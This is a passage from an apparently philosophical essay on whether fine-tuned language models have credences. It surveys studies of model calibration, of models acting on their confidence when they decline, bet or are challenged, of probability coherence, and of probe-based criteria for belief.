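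Models released around the same time can differ a great deal in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence group. On the clean version of the questions, these answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version and mildly overconfident on a version in which the evidence was buried.

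The largest recent error comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each one and then tried to solve them. After removing problems that were badly stated or already solved, the researchers had 87 left:

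| Stated chance of solving the problem | Number of problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. If its forecasts had been right and the problems independent, the chance of solving so few would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. Some of the problems were related, so this figure overstates the evidence, but chance is still not a plausible explanation for the gap.

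The model's overconfidence probably looked worse because it picked the most promising problems from a large field, and anyone who does that will tend to pick problems whose chances they have overestimated. The task was also very different from a quiz, and Khaitan and colleagues note that human mathematicians often misjudge which problems they can solve. So the gap of 51 points doesn't show that the model is many times more overconfident than people.

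The forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 71%, though this is a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems. The model was far too confident, but it seems to meet the weaker requirement that a believer be right more often when more confident.

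## Do poorly calibrated models act on their confidence?

Poorly calibrated models often act on their confidence. Fine-tuned models with badly calibrated confidence are more likely to decline a question when they are less confident, and the most capable models' stated probabilities predict many of their decisions. But some models have also bet against their own forecasts, sometimes more than half the time. A model's calibration is a poor guide to whether it will act on its confidence.

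If we identify credences by their effects, this evidence matters more than calibration for deciding whether a model has them. The chip game gave the same kind of evidence about people.

### Declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence determines when it declines to answer. They gave four fine-tuned models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question asked who received an engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options included Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. The experiment had four phases.

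In phase 1, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option. In a separate request, they had the model rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Both measures therefore date from before the model could decline, and both were badly calibrated:

| Model | Calibration error, token probability (points) | Calibration error, verbal (points) | AUROC, token probability (%) | AUROC, verbal (%) |
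|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 26.6 | 74.6 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.8 | 24.1 | 63.1 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 24.2 | 15.9 | 68.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 29.0 | 18.7 | 70.3 | 60.4 |

The researchers then corrected the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which cut their calibration error to between 3 and 11 points, and used the corrected figures to predict what the models would do. They made the correction outside the models, using other questions with known answers, so the experiment still tested models that were as badly calibrated as before. The corrected figures predicted declining better than the raw ones, perhaps because raw probabilities cluster near 100% and scaling spreads them out.

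In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. The instructions urged caution and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its choices roughly followed this curve:

chance of declining = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

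Here C is the model's corrected confidence from phase 1, T is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline, and τ sets how gradually it shifts from declining to answering as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.2. With these values, the curve gives a 79% chance of declining when confidence is 0.5 and a 34% chance when it is 0.9. Confidence was a much better predictor of declining than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia. Even so, most of the variation in declining remained unexplained.

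A correlation like this doesn't show that confidence affects whether Gemma declines, so in phase 3 the researchers changed Gemma's internal state directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over declining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions on which it only barely favoured an answer. On 500 new questions, they added this difference to Gemma's internal activity or subtracted it. Gemma declined about 28% of the time with no change, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

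This is strong evidence that something inside Gemma controls whether it declines, but it is less clear that confidence alone does so. The researchers chose the questions by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the difference they added may partly encode a readiness to decline. The two sets of questions differed more in the best answer's probability (64% against 29%) than in the probability of declining (12% against 27%), which suggests that confidence in the answer was the larger part. Kumaran and colleagues also estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between declining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the decision rule. The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lower probability of declining is almost the same thing as declining less often.

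In phase 4, the researchers told the models to decline unless their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models declined more as the threshold rose and less when their phase 1 confidence was higher, but most followed the instruction only loosely. At 80% confidence, a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Qwen at 67% and GPT-4o at 46%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma decline most often at the 100% threshold.

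The models' verbal confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs not far above the 50% expected from chance. Yet for all four models, it helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although it added very little for DeepSeek in phase 4. Models can evidently act on a signal that carries little information about whether they are right.

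The researchers also checked whether Gemma declined based on better, hidden information about its mistakes. Its internal activity just before answering carried a little information about whether the answer would be correct, but this didn't help predict when Gemma would decline once they had accounted for the two measures of confidence. As far as they could tell, Gemma declined when its confidence was low, whether or not it was wrong.

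### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between confidence and action. They tested seven fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations. Depending on the situation, they measured confidence using token probabilities, the model's stated confidence or how often 100 sampled answers agreed.

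For the bets, they used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first asked each model for its forecast. In a separate request, they showed it a market price based on the site's own forecast, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Some instructions told the model to maximise its expected money, which means staking everything on the better side. Others told it to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, for which the best bet on "Yes" is:

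share of money to stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the model's credence and m is the price, both as probabilities. A model with a credence of 0.554 facing a price of 0.454 should stake $18.30. Under either instruction, the model should bet on "Yes" if its credence is above the price and on "No" if it is below. For example, a model with a credence of 40% should bet on "Yes" at a price of 25%, even though 40% is below even odds.

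No model chose the side its forecast favoured in more than 79% of bets, whichever instruction and measure of confidence the researchers used. The GPT models often bet against their own forecasts more than half the time. Every model except Gemma 2 always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin priced at 25% or 75%, so the models weren't simply unable to do the task. Each model's choices of side under the two instructions had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets weren't random either.

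The other two situations demanded less of the models. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, the researchers told the models their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less, or stood by their answers more, as confidence rose. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the rate moved in the right direction from every group to the next.

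Most models searched less when they were more confident, but the relationship was usually moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. When challenged, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities and 0.59 when they used sampled answers. Its behaviour was the same in both cases, so at least one of these measures failed to capture much of what guided it.

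Pal and colleagues then checked whether better-calibrated models acted more consistently. Across eight combinations of situation and measure, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Task accuracy correlated more strongly with consistency, averaging 0.51. With seven models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so the results don't rule out a moderate link between calibration and consistency, but they do count against assuming that a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

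### Did the market price change the models' credences?

The models gave their forecasts before seeing a price and placed their bets after seeing one. A sensible forecaster may well revise their estimate after learning that many others put an event at 45%. If the models did the same, a bet that conflicts with an earlier forecast might still fit the model's credence when it placed the bet. The instructions discouraged this by saying that the market might be wrong and telling the models to form their own estimates first, but the models could already see the price.

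However, the simplest kind of revision wouldn't change the side. Suppose the model moves part of the way from its forecast p towards the price m, keeping a weight w on its own view:

new credence = w × p + (1 − w) × m

new credence − m = w × (p − m)

As long as w is above zero, the new credence is on the same side of the price as the old one, so the model should bet less but not switch sides. If it gave up its own view entirely, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and since the instructions required a bet, it might choose almost at random. That could explain bets that match the old credence about half the time, but not bets that match it much less often.

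A switch can make sense if the model treats the price as separate evidence. Suppose its forecast is 60% and the price is 70%, so that based on its forecast alone it should bet on "No". If it started from 50% and the market's evidence is independent of its own, it should multiply the odds of 1.5 and 2.33 to get 3.5, or about 78%, and bet on "Yes". But the people forecasting on Metaculus probably know much of what the model knows, so such a large revision would rarely be justified.

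Besides the price, the model's opportunity to reason also changed. The researchers had the model answer with a single letter when they measured token probabilities, but it could reason before betting, and its credence may have changed as it reasoned.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small models change their stated probabilities when a decision is at stake. They described a case, such as a student who had failed every course, and asked for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out. In a new request, they gave the same evidence, added how bad each possible mistake would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision. The added information is not evidence about whether the student will drop out, but the stated probabilities shifted by about 10 to 27 points more than random variation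 would explain.

A change of credence can't explain all the inconsistency, though. When the small models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions conflicted with the probability they gave in the same response. Reasoning first cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Pal and colleagues didn't report the models' probabilities after they had seen the price, so their results can't show how many bets conflicted with the probabilities the models would have given at that point. They think the inconsistency may come partly from how confidence was measured, and that models may also lack a fixed confidence that guides all their decisions.

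### One hidden degree of belief

A single forecast and a single bet may both be noisy signs of the same underlying credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this by asking language models for many answers and decisions about each case and checking whether one hidden number could predict them all.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

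For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate requests. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "Somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest came in matched sets of three, which should lead to the same choice. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%, treat a missed case as twice as costly as a needless screening, or decide whether to take a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one breaks even when:

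probability = 1 / (r + 1)

The statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. The average probability that the model states is set equal to z, and each decision follows this rule:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The researchers estimate α and β for each kind of decision, with β above zero so that a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. For example, if α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model acts 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% of the time when z is 1/3 and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. With a larger β, the model goes from rarely acting to usually acting over a narrower range of z.

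This procedure doesn't use the truth about the patient, player or experiment. So a model that was badly overconfident about kidney disease could fit perfectly, as long as its decisions were overconfident in the same way.

After fitting the rules to some cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases they put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

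When the researchers fitted the rules to two domains and two ways of presenting the decision, the rules also accurately predicted the most capable models' choices in the remaining domain and presentation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Weaker models also tended to treat equivalent decisions differently. For example, they often needed a higher z to act when the decision was presented as a bet. A model's stated probabilities and bets could come from the same hidden state even when they seem incoherent together. Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet on it that wins two points or loses one, which is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. If the model becomes steadily more willing to take such bets as its stated probability rises, and is equally likely to accept or refuse at 70%, the error could be in how it turns that state into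 numbers and choices. Two thermometers can likewise track the same temperature even if one has the wrong scale. Caution about bets could also raise the probability at which the model starts to accept them, as it can in people.

A sceptic could object that a simple risk calculator would pass this test too. If it turned a patient's age and weight into a score and used that score to answer all 16 questions, the score would predict every answer. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. In another experiment, they had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning it had produced. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also generally predicted other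 answers given after the same piece better than those given after a different one. So, unlike the calculator's score, the degree of belief that predicts a model's decisions depends on the model's own reasoning as well as the facts of the case.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. In Smolin and Wilder's examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructed thresholds, and it is much newer than any model Pal and colleagues tested. Weaker models did worse in both studies. But GPT-4o often bet against its forecasts in one experiment, while in others it acted fairly consistently with its confidence, declining questions more often when it was less confident and standing by its answers more often when it was more confident.

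The tests GPT-4o did well on only require a model to do more or less of something as its confidence changes. The statistical model is similarly loose, because it allows a different switching point for each kind of decision. The bets are stricter, because a model's credence has to stay on the right side of the price. If its forecast is 50% and the price is 45%, a fall of six points would reverse the bet. Shifts as large as those in the small models could therefore reverse many bets while leaving the order of the model's credences mostly unchanged.

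This doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when challenged, since that test requires only the right order. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it ignores the size of each change. A model that almost always stood by its answers could get a low score from small chance differences between the groups. Some models may also defer to users for reasons that have little to do with confidence.

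### Coherence

A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found that the models of the time didn't give coherent probabilities for claims whose truth was uncertain. The playing-card example showed that calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) introduced CoherenceBench, which tests the same models for both calibration and coherence.

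Its best-known result is that a Qwen model was less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. The test uses questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Casablanca* born?" The easier version supplies the answer to the first step and asks where Michael Curtiz was born. The researchers measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, and counted a violation whenever the model was more confident on the full question than on the easier one.

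But a coherent person can do this. Someone who is sure that Alfred Hitchcock directed *Casablanca* and was born in London will confidently answer "London" when asked where the film's director was born. On learning that the director was Curtiz, they may have no idea where he was born. Their mistake about the director broke no rule of probability. The 31% therefore includes an unknown number of coherent cases. Even when the measured confidences do break a rule, the measure might be at fault, since how often sampled answers agree may not reflect the model's credence.

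In another of the test's results, which is harder to explain away, the same model was asked about each of its own competing answers to a question and was often nearly certain of all of them. Only one could be right, so its confidence in them should have added up to 1, but on average the total was off by about 5 for verbal confidence and 4 for token probabilities. These measures were also very badly calibrated, so this isn't an example of confidence that is well calibrated but incoherent. Common ways of reducing calibration error left the incoherence unchanged, which is better evidence that calibration and coherence are separate.

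How incoherent models seem also depends on whether small errors count. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it supported a statement, both alone and given another statement. They checked these estimates against a version of the probability rules that allows statements to be neither true nor false. At most 0.21% of the pairs fitted the rules exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair fit was only 1.5 points for statements about city locations and 6.2 points for word definitions.

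Dies and colleagues also compared beliefs that a model held equally strongly but that differed in stability, meaning how well they survived when combined with other things the model didn't reject. When the researchers challenged the model, its support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 comparisons. Most of these differences were too uncertain to be convincing individually, but together they suggest that a model's response to a challenge depends on more than its confidence in a single statement.

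### How calibration and action come apart

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's decisions contain information about the outcome that its stated probability doesn't. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model is perfectly calibrated on these patients. But suppose it recommends treating 40 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and only 10 of the other 60 are ill. Its decisions then separate sick patients from healthy ones better than its stated probabilities do, so it can't be acting on the 30% alone.

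An overconfident model can pass the same test. If it assigns a 90% probability of illness to patients who are ill 70% of the time, and its decisions provide no further information about which of them are ill, it may still be acting on its stated probability. The test also requires the model's choices to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises, but it doesn't assume how much the model values each outcome. In four medical settings, the researchers found that models' decisions revealed extra information, though only a little for the strongest models.

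Training can also make models' decisions match their stated probabilities more often without improving their calibration. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that small models often decided against their own stated probabilities, then trained them to keep the probability they had first given and choose the action it supported. The training didn't use information about which events had happened, so it didn't reward better calibration. When the models answered without reasoning first, the training reduced the share of conflicting decisions in all six models, including on subjects it hadn't covered.

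There is stronger evidence that poorly calibrated confidence can guide a model's actions than that well-calibrated confidence can fail to. GPT-4o's verbal confidence was off by 27 points and barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but it still helped predict when the model would decline. The main evidence that well-calibrated confidence can fail to guide actions comes from bets that models placed after seeing a price, and from correlations across only seven models.

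## Does the human case carry over to fine-tuned models?

The human case carries over only in part. If people can have badly calibrated credences, then a fine-tuned model's bad calibration doesn't rule out credences either. But human overconfidence is no reason to think that a model has credences. Evidence for that has to come from how the model behaves and what happens inside it.

### What a counterexample establishes

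Overconfident people have credences despite being poorly calibrated, so having credences doesn't require good calibration. But this doesn't show that any other poorly calibrated system, such as a poorly calibrated fine-tuned model, has credences.

An opponent could give up the general claim and say that only machines need to be well calibrated to have credences. People aren't a counterexample to that, but the opponent would have to explain why machines are different. Perhaps the difference is that we have plenty of other evidence that people have credences and much less that machines do. That would make calibration more valuable as evidence about machines, but it wouldn't show that a machine can't have credences without being well calibrated.

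Our other evidence about people comes from how they act, reason and respond to evidence. Some models also act on their confidence, for example when they decline to answer. Whether models respond to evidence is more disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that believers must be able to change their beliefs when they get strong evidence against them. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to do this.

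Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. They cite an experiment by Sang Michael Xie and others in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, saw examples that followed a hidden pattern. Its guesses improved as it saw more examples, much as those of an ideal reasoner using the rules of probability would. A model usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

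Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful because they find it hard to say what a model's evidence would be. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others, and a model that only processes text doesn't perceive anything. But someone who reads a notice that their train isn't running has evidence of this without seeing the empty track. A model can process the same notice, and if it then advises taking the bus, it seems to be responding to evidence in much the same way.

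### Calibration as evidence

Something can have credences without being well calibrated, but good calibration is still evidence that it has them. Similarly, someone can have flu without a cough, but a cough makes flu more likely.

Suppose that 20% of systems with credences are well calibrated, and only 10% of systems without them are. These figures are invented. Suppose also that, before we test a certain system, we think it is equally likely to have credences or not. Then:

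P(credences | good calibration) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

P(credences | poor calibration) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

Good calibration raises the probability that a system has credences from 50% to 67%, but poor calibration lowers it only to 47%. Suppose 1,000 systems have credences and 1,000 don't. Of the 300 that are well calibrated, 200 (67%) have credences. Of the 1,700 that are poorly calibrated, 800 (47%) do. Poor calibration is so common in both groups that it hardly helps distinguish them.

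Nobody knows the true figures. To estimate them, we would need systems that we already knew to have or lack credences. There is little agreement about which systems those are, apart from people and some obvious cases such as almanacs. We would also have to decide how many almanacs to include. With enough of them, good calibration might be more common among systems without credences than among systems with them. If we swapped the two figures in the example, good calibration would lower the probability of credences to 33%. The figures would also depend on the questions we asked, since the same people can look well or badly calibrated on different tests.

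Training may also explain a language model's calibration whether or not the model has credences. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, base models are well calibrated because any easily corrected miscalibration would make them worse at predicting text. Suppose that 90% of base models would therefore be well calibrated, with or without credences. If we initially gave a base model a 50% chance of having credences, finding it well calibrated would leave that chance at 50%. Likewise, if right-or-wrong rewards make almost any model overconfident, overconfidence is no evidence against credences. Good calibration would be better evidence on questions very unlike those in training, where training doesn't explain it so easily.

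### Where the errors come from

People's overconfidence seems to come partly from random error, partly from limited or misleading evidence, and partly from giving too little thought to how they might be wrong. Fine-tuning may instead change the answers a model produces without changing its internal estimate of how likely they are to be correct.

A saleswoman whose employer pays her a bonus for sounding sure might, after a few years, say "definitely" about every product. Customers could no longer tell from her words how confident she is, but she would still have credences, and we could learn about them from what she buys for herself. If fine-tuned models are like her, their credences could be much better calibrated than their outputs.

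Temperature scaling can correct a fine-tuned model's numbers, which shows that information about which answers are likely to be right has survived. It doesn't show whether the error was in the model's credences or only in its outputs, because relabelling also improves the forecasts of the judge who trusts the barometer too much, and that judge's credences really are too extreme. The comparison with the saleswoman also assumes that the model had credences before it was fine-tuned. She had them before she took the job, but it is disputed whether base models have any.

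Poor calibration doesn't show that a fine-tuned model lacks credences, whether the error is in the credences or only in the outputs. If the error is only in the outputs, we haven't measured the calibration of the model's credences. If it is in the credences, the model resembles an overconfident person. The difference between people and models matters more for the claim that fine-tuned models are overconfident in the way people are, since that is true only if the error is in the credences.

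It is also unclear what a model's credence would be. Suppose a model gives "yes" a token probability of 99%, outputs the sentence "I am 80% sure", and has an internal state from which researchers estimate 70%. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of such questions, the model is badly calibrated by the first two measures and perfectly calibrated by the third. People can also say one thing and bet as if they believed another, but we have long experience of working out what people think from what they say and do.

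### Could the measurements miss a model's credences?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them, so most statements about particular models' credences could be false.

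In support of the first claim, they point out that many of these researchers want to make models honest. A model can be honest about its confidence only if that confidence is distinct from the number it gives, so the researchers can't simply be using "confidence" as a name for the number.

In considering whether models have credences, Keeling and Street set aside what models say about themselves, because models learn to imitate people, who often talk about their confidence. A better argument would be that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may only be using statistical patterns in language.

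Researchers have also trained probes, small separate programs that predict something from a model's internal activity. Some probes predict whether a statement is true with better than chance accuracy. Keeling and Street think this makes it more plausible that models have beliefs, but doesn't establish that they do. If a model had stronger desires for true statements than for false ones, a probe could use those desires instead. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

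They then examine three ways of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model picks each token partly at random, so a reply of "75%" is only one of several it could have given and may not match its credence.

We could instead ask the same question many times and see how often the model says "yes". The trouble is that the result depends on settings chosen by the user. One of these is the temperature, which divides the model's log-odds in the same way as temperature scaling. Another removes unlikely tokens by keeping only the most likely ones, up to a chosen share of the total probability. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no" at a temperature of 1, the settings have these effects:

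| Settings | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 |
| Temperature 1 | 70 |
| Temperature 2 | 60 |
| Temperature 1, keeping only the top 60% of probability | 100 |

In the last case, "yes" alone makes up more than 60% of the probability, so the model can't say anything else. Changing these settings presumably doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, and keeping every token. Even with those settings, they see no clear reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. Their suggestion also suits base models better than fine-tuned ones. In a base model, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are its estimates of how likely each token is to come next, but reward training adjusts those probabilities to earn higher rewards.

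The third method uses token probabilities directly, but words such as "probably" make this difficult. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", those percentages have to be combined with the degree of confidence that "probably" expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any one of these measurements, but weaker reasons to doubt that the measurements carry information about credences. People's reports also vary from one occasion to the next and depend on how we ask, yet we treat their reports and choices as imperfect signs of the same state. Smolin and Wilder later did the same for models and found that one hidden number could predict many of the most capable models' reports and decisions. This supplies some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, though it doesn't show what the hidden state is.

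### Could the better-calibrated model be the one without credences?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs, while models fine-tuned to be truthful may well have them. They grant that both kinds of model may have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

They hold that beliefs differ from other states in having truth as their standard. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them more confidence in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it has not. In a base model, an internal state works as it should if it helps to predict text. An accurate picture of the world will often help, but if a simpler, inaccurate picture worked better, there would be nothing wrong with the model using it.

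Fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful replies, training favours internal states that lead to them, and being true can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera could have a similar effect, as could training it from the start on text that developers selected for being true.

Their definition of credence compares a model's probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing. Agreement includes longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more", while refusals to answer don't count either way. They also leave out replies such as "I am quite sure", so that they can ask whether a model's expressed certainty matches its credence. This partly answers the objection about "probably", though it doesn't show that the remaining replies are the right ones to measure. The definition also covers only the beliefs a model reveals, so it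 would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie.

We can calculate this figure for a base model too, but if the model has no beliefs, the figure isn't a credence. GPT-4 became worse calibrated when OpenAI fine-tuned it. If the fine-tuning rewarded truthfulness in the right way, the fine-tuned model might have credences even though the better-calibrated base model had none. Anyone who used calibration to decide which version had credences would then choose the wrong one.

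Hofweber and colleagues raise a problem for their own view. Human raters may reward what they believe instead of what is true. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model will get higher ratings for saying "Sydney" than "Canberra". The function of its internal states might then be to match the raters' opinions. The same could be said of a child who learns geography from a teacher, and we still think the child has beliefs. But the child can also look at a map, and would normally treat the teacher's mistake as a mistake.

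Rewarding correct answers avoids this problem when developers check the answers against a reliable key. So the training that most directly rewards truth could do the most to give a model beliefs. According to Damani and colleagues, this training also often makes calibration worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject arguments that models can't have beliefs because their training only rewards them for predicting text. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people still came to track the truth about many things because it was useful. This comparison also creates a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues. If an internal state of a base model can't have truth as its standard because it is only a means of predicting text, then human beliefs might not either, since they were originally a means of surviving and reproducing.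 Hofweber and colleagues could reply that human beliefs have since acquired that standard, but they would have to explain how, and why the same couldn't happen in a base model.

Their view also has an odd consequence. They say training on true text can give a model beliefs if developers selected the text for being true, but not if it just happened to be true. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical text, and only one company chose the text for its truth. The models would give the same answers and have the same internal activity, but on this view only one could have beliefs. If credences are instead identified by their functional role, either both models have them or neither does. That seems more plausible, so it would be unwise to conclude that base models lack credences just because of how they were trained.

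### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, in a state that marks statements as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that the model uses in producing its output. The more fully such a state meets their four criteria, the more useful they think it is to call it a belief. Experimenters can offer people bets or pay them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's internal activity far more precisely than a person's.

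The first criterion is accuracy, meaning that the state should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. If the state comes in degrees, researchers can measure its accuracy with the Brier score or a similar measure. A model can meet this criterion without being well calibrated. If it were 99% sure of simple facts and right about 95% of them, it would be overconfident but would pass easily. Herrmann and Levinstein mention calibration only in a footnote, where they suggest that researchers might also test statements such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", which no model could reasonably be sure of.

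They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, as Lewis's principle of charity does. They accept that this may be more attractive philosophically, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet, and true beliefs better explain why models succeed at so many tasks. So their accuracy criterion is partly a practical way of finding beliefs, and a state that failed it could still be a belief.

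High accuracy also isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that told true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their own earlier tests of these probes, also reported in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025). When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing, so the probes weren't simply detecting truth.

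The second criterion is coherence, which means the state should be roughly consistent, including when we reword a statement. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that marked statements as both true and easy to check online might also be coherent.

The third is uniformity, which requires the state to take the same form whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this in 2023. The pattern of activity that distinguished true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements contained a negation.

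The last criterion is use, meaning the model relies on the state when it produces its answers. Suppose someone wants to save money and asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. Researchers could alter the activity that seems to mark "75 is bigger than 50" as true. If the model then recommends the $75 record player as the cheaper one, it was probably using that activity as a belief about the numbers.

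Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They applied probes to the models' main internal activity and to single attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Changing the activity along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, as the use criterion requires. Coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data produced directions for truth that held across subjects, which suggests that the lack of uniformity found earlier may be partly due to narrow data. The results for attention heads were especially encouraging.

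Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies mental states by their functional roles. This is good evidence for something like belief, but a credence also has to come in degrees, and a state that only marked each statement as true or false could meet all four criteria. To look for credences, researchers could change the state by different amounts and see whether the model becomes correspondingly more or less likely to commit to an answer. Kumaran and colleagues did something close to this when they made Gemma more or less likely to decline to answer, though they may have changed its readiness to decline as well as its confidence.

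Probes alone may also be unable to settle the question. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses the same four criteria and argues that researchers need behavioural evidence too. The use criterion already supports this view, since a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found.

### Do models behave like believers?

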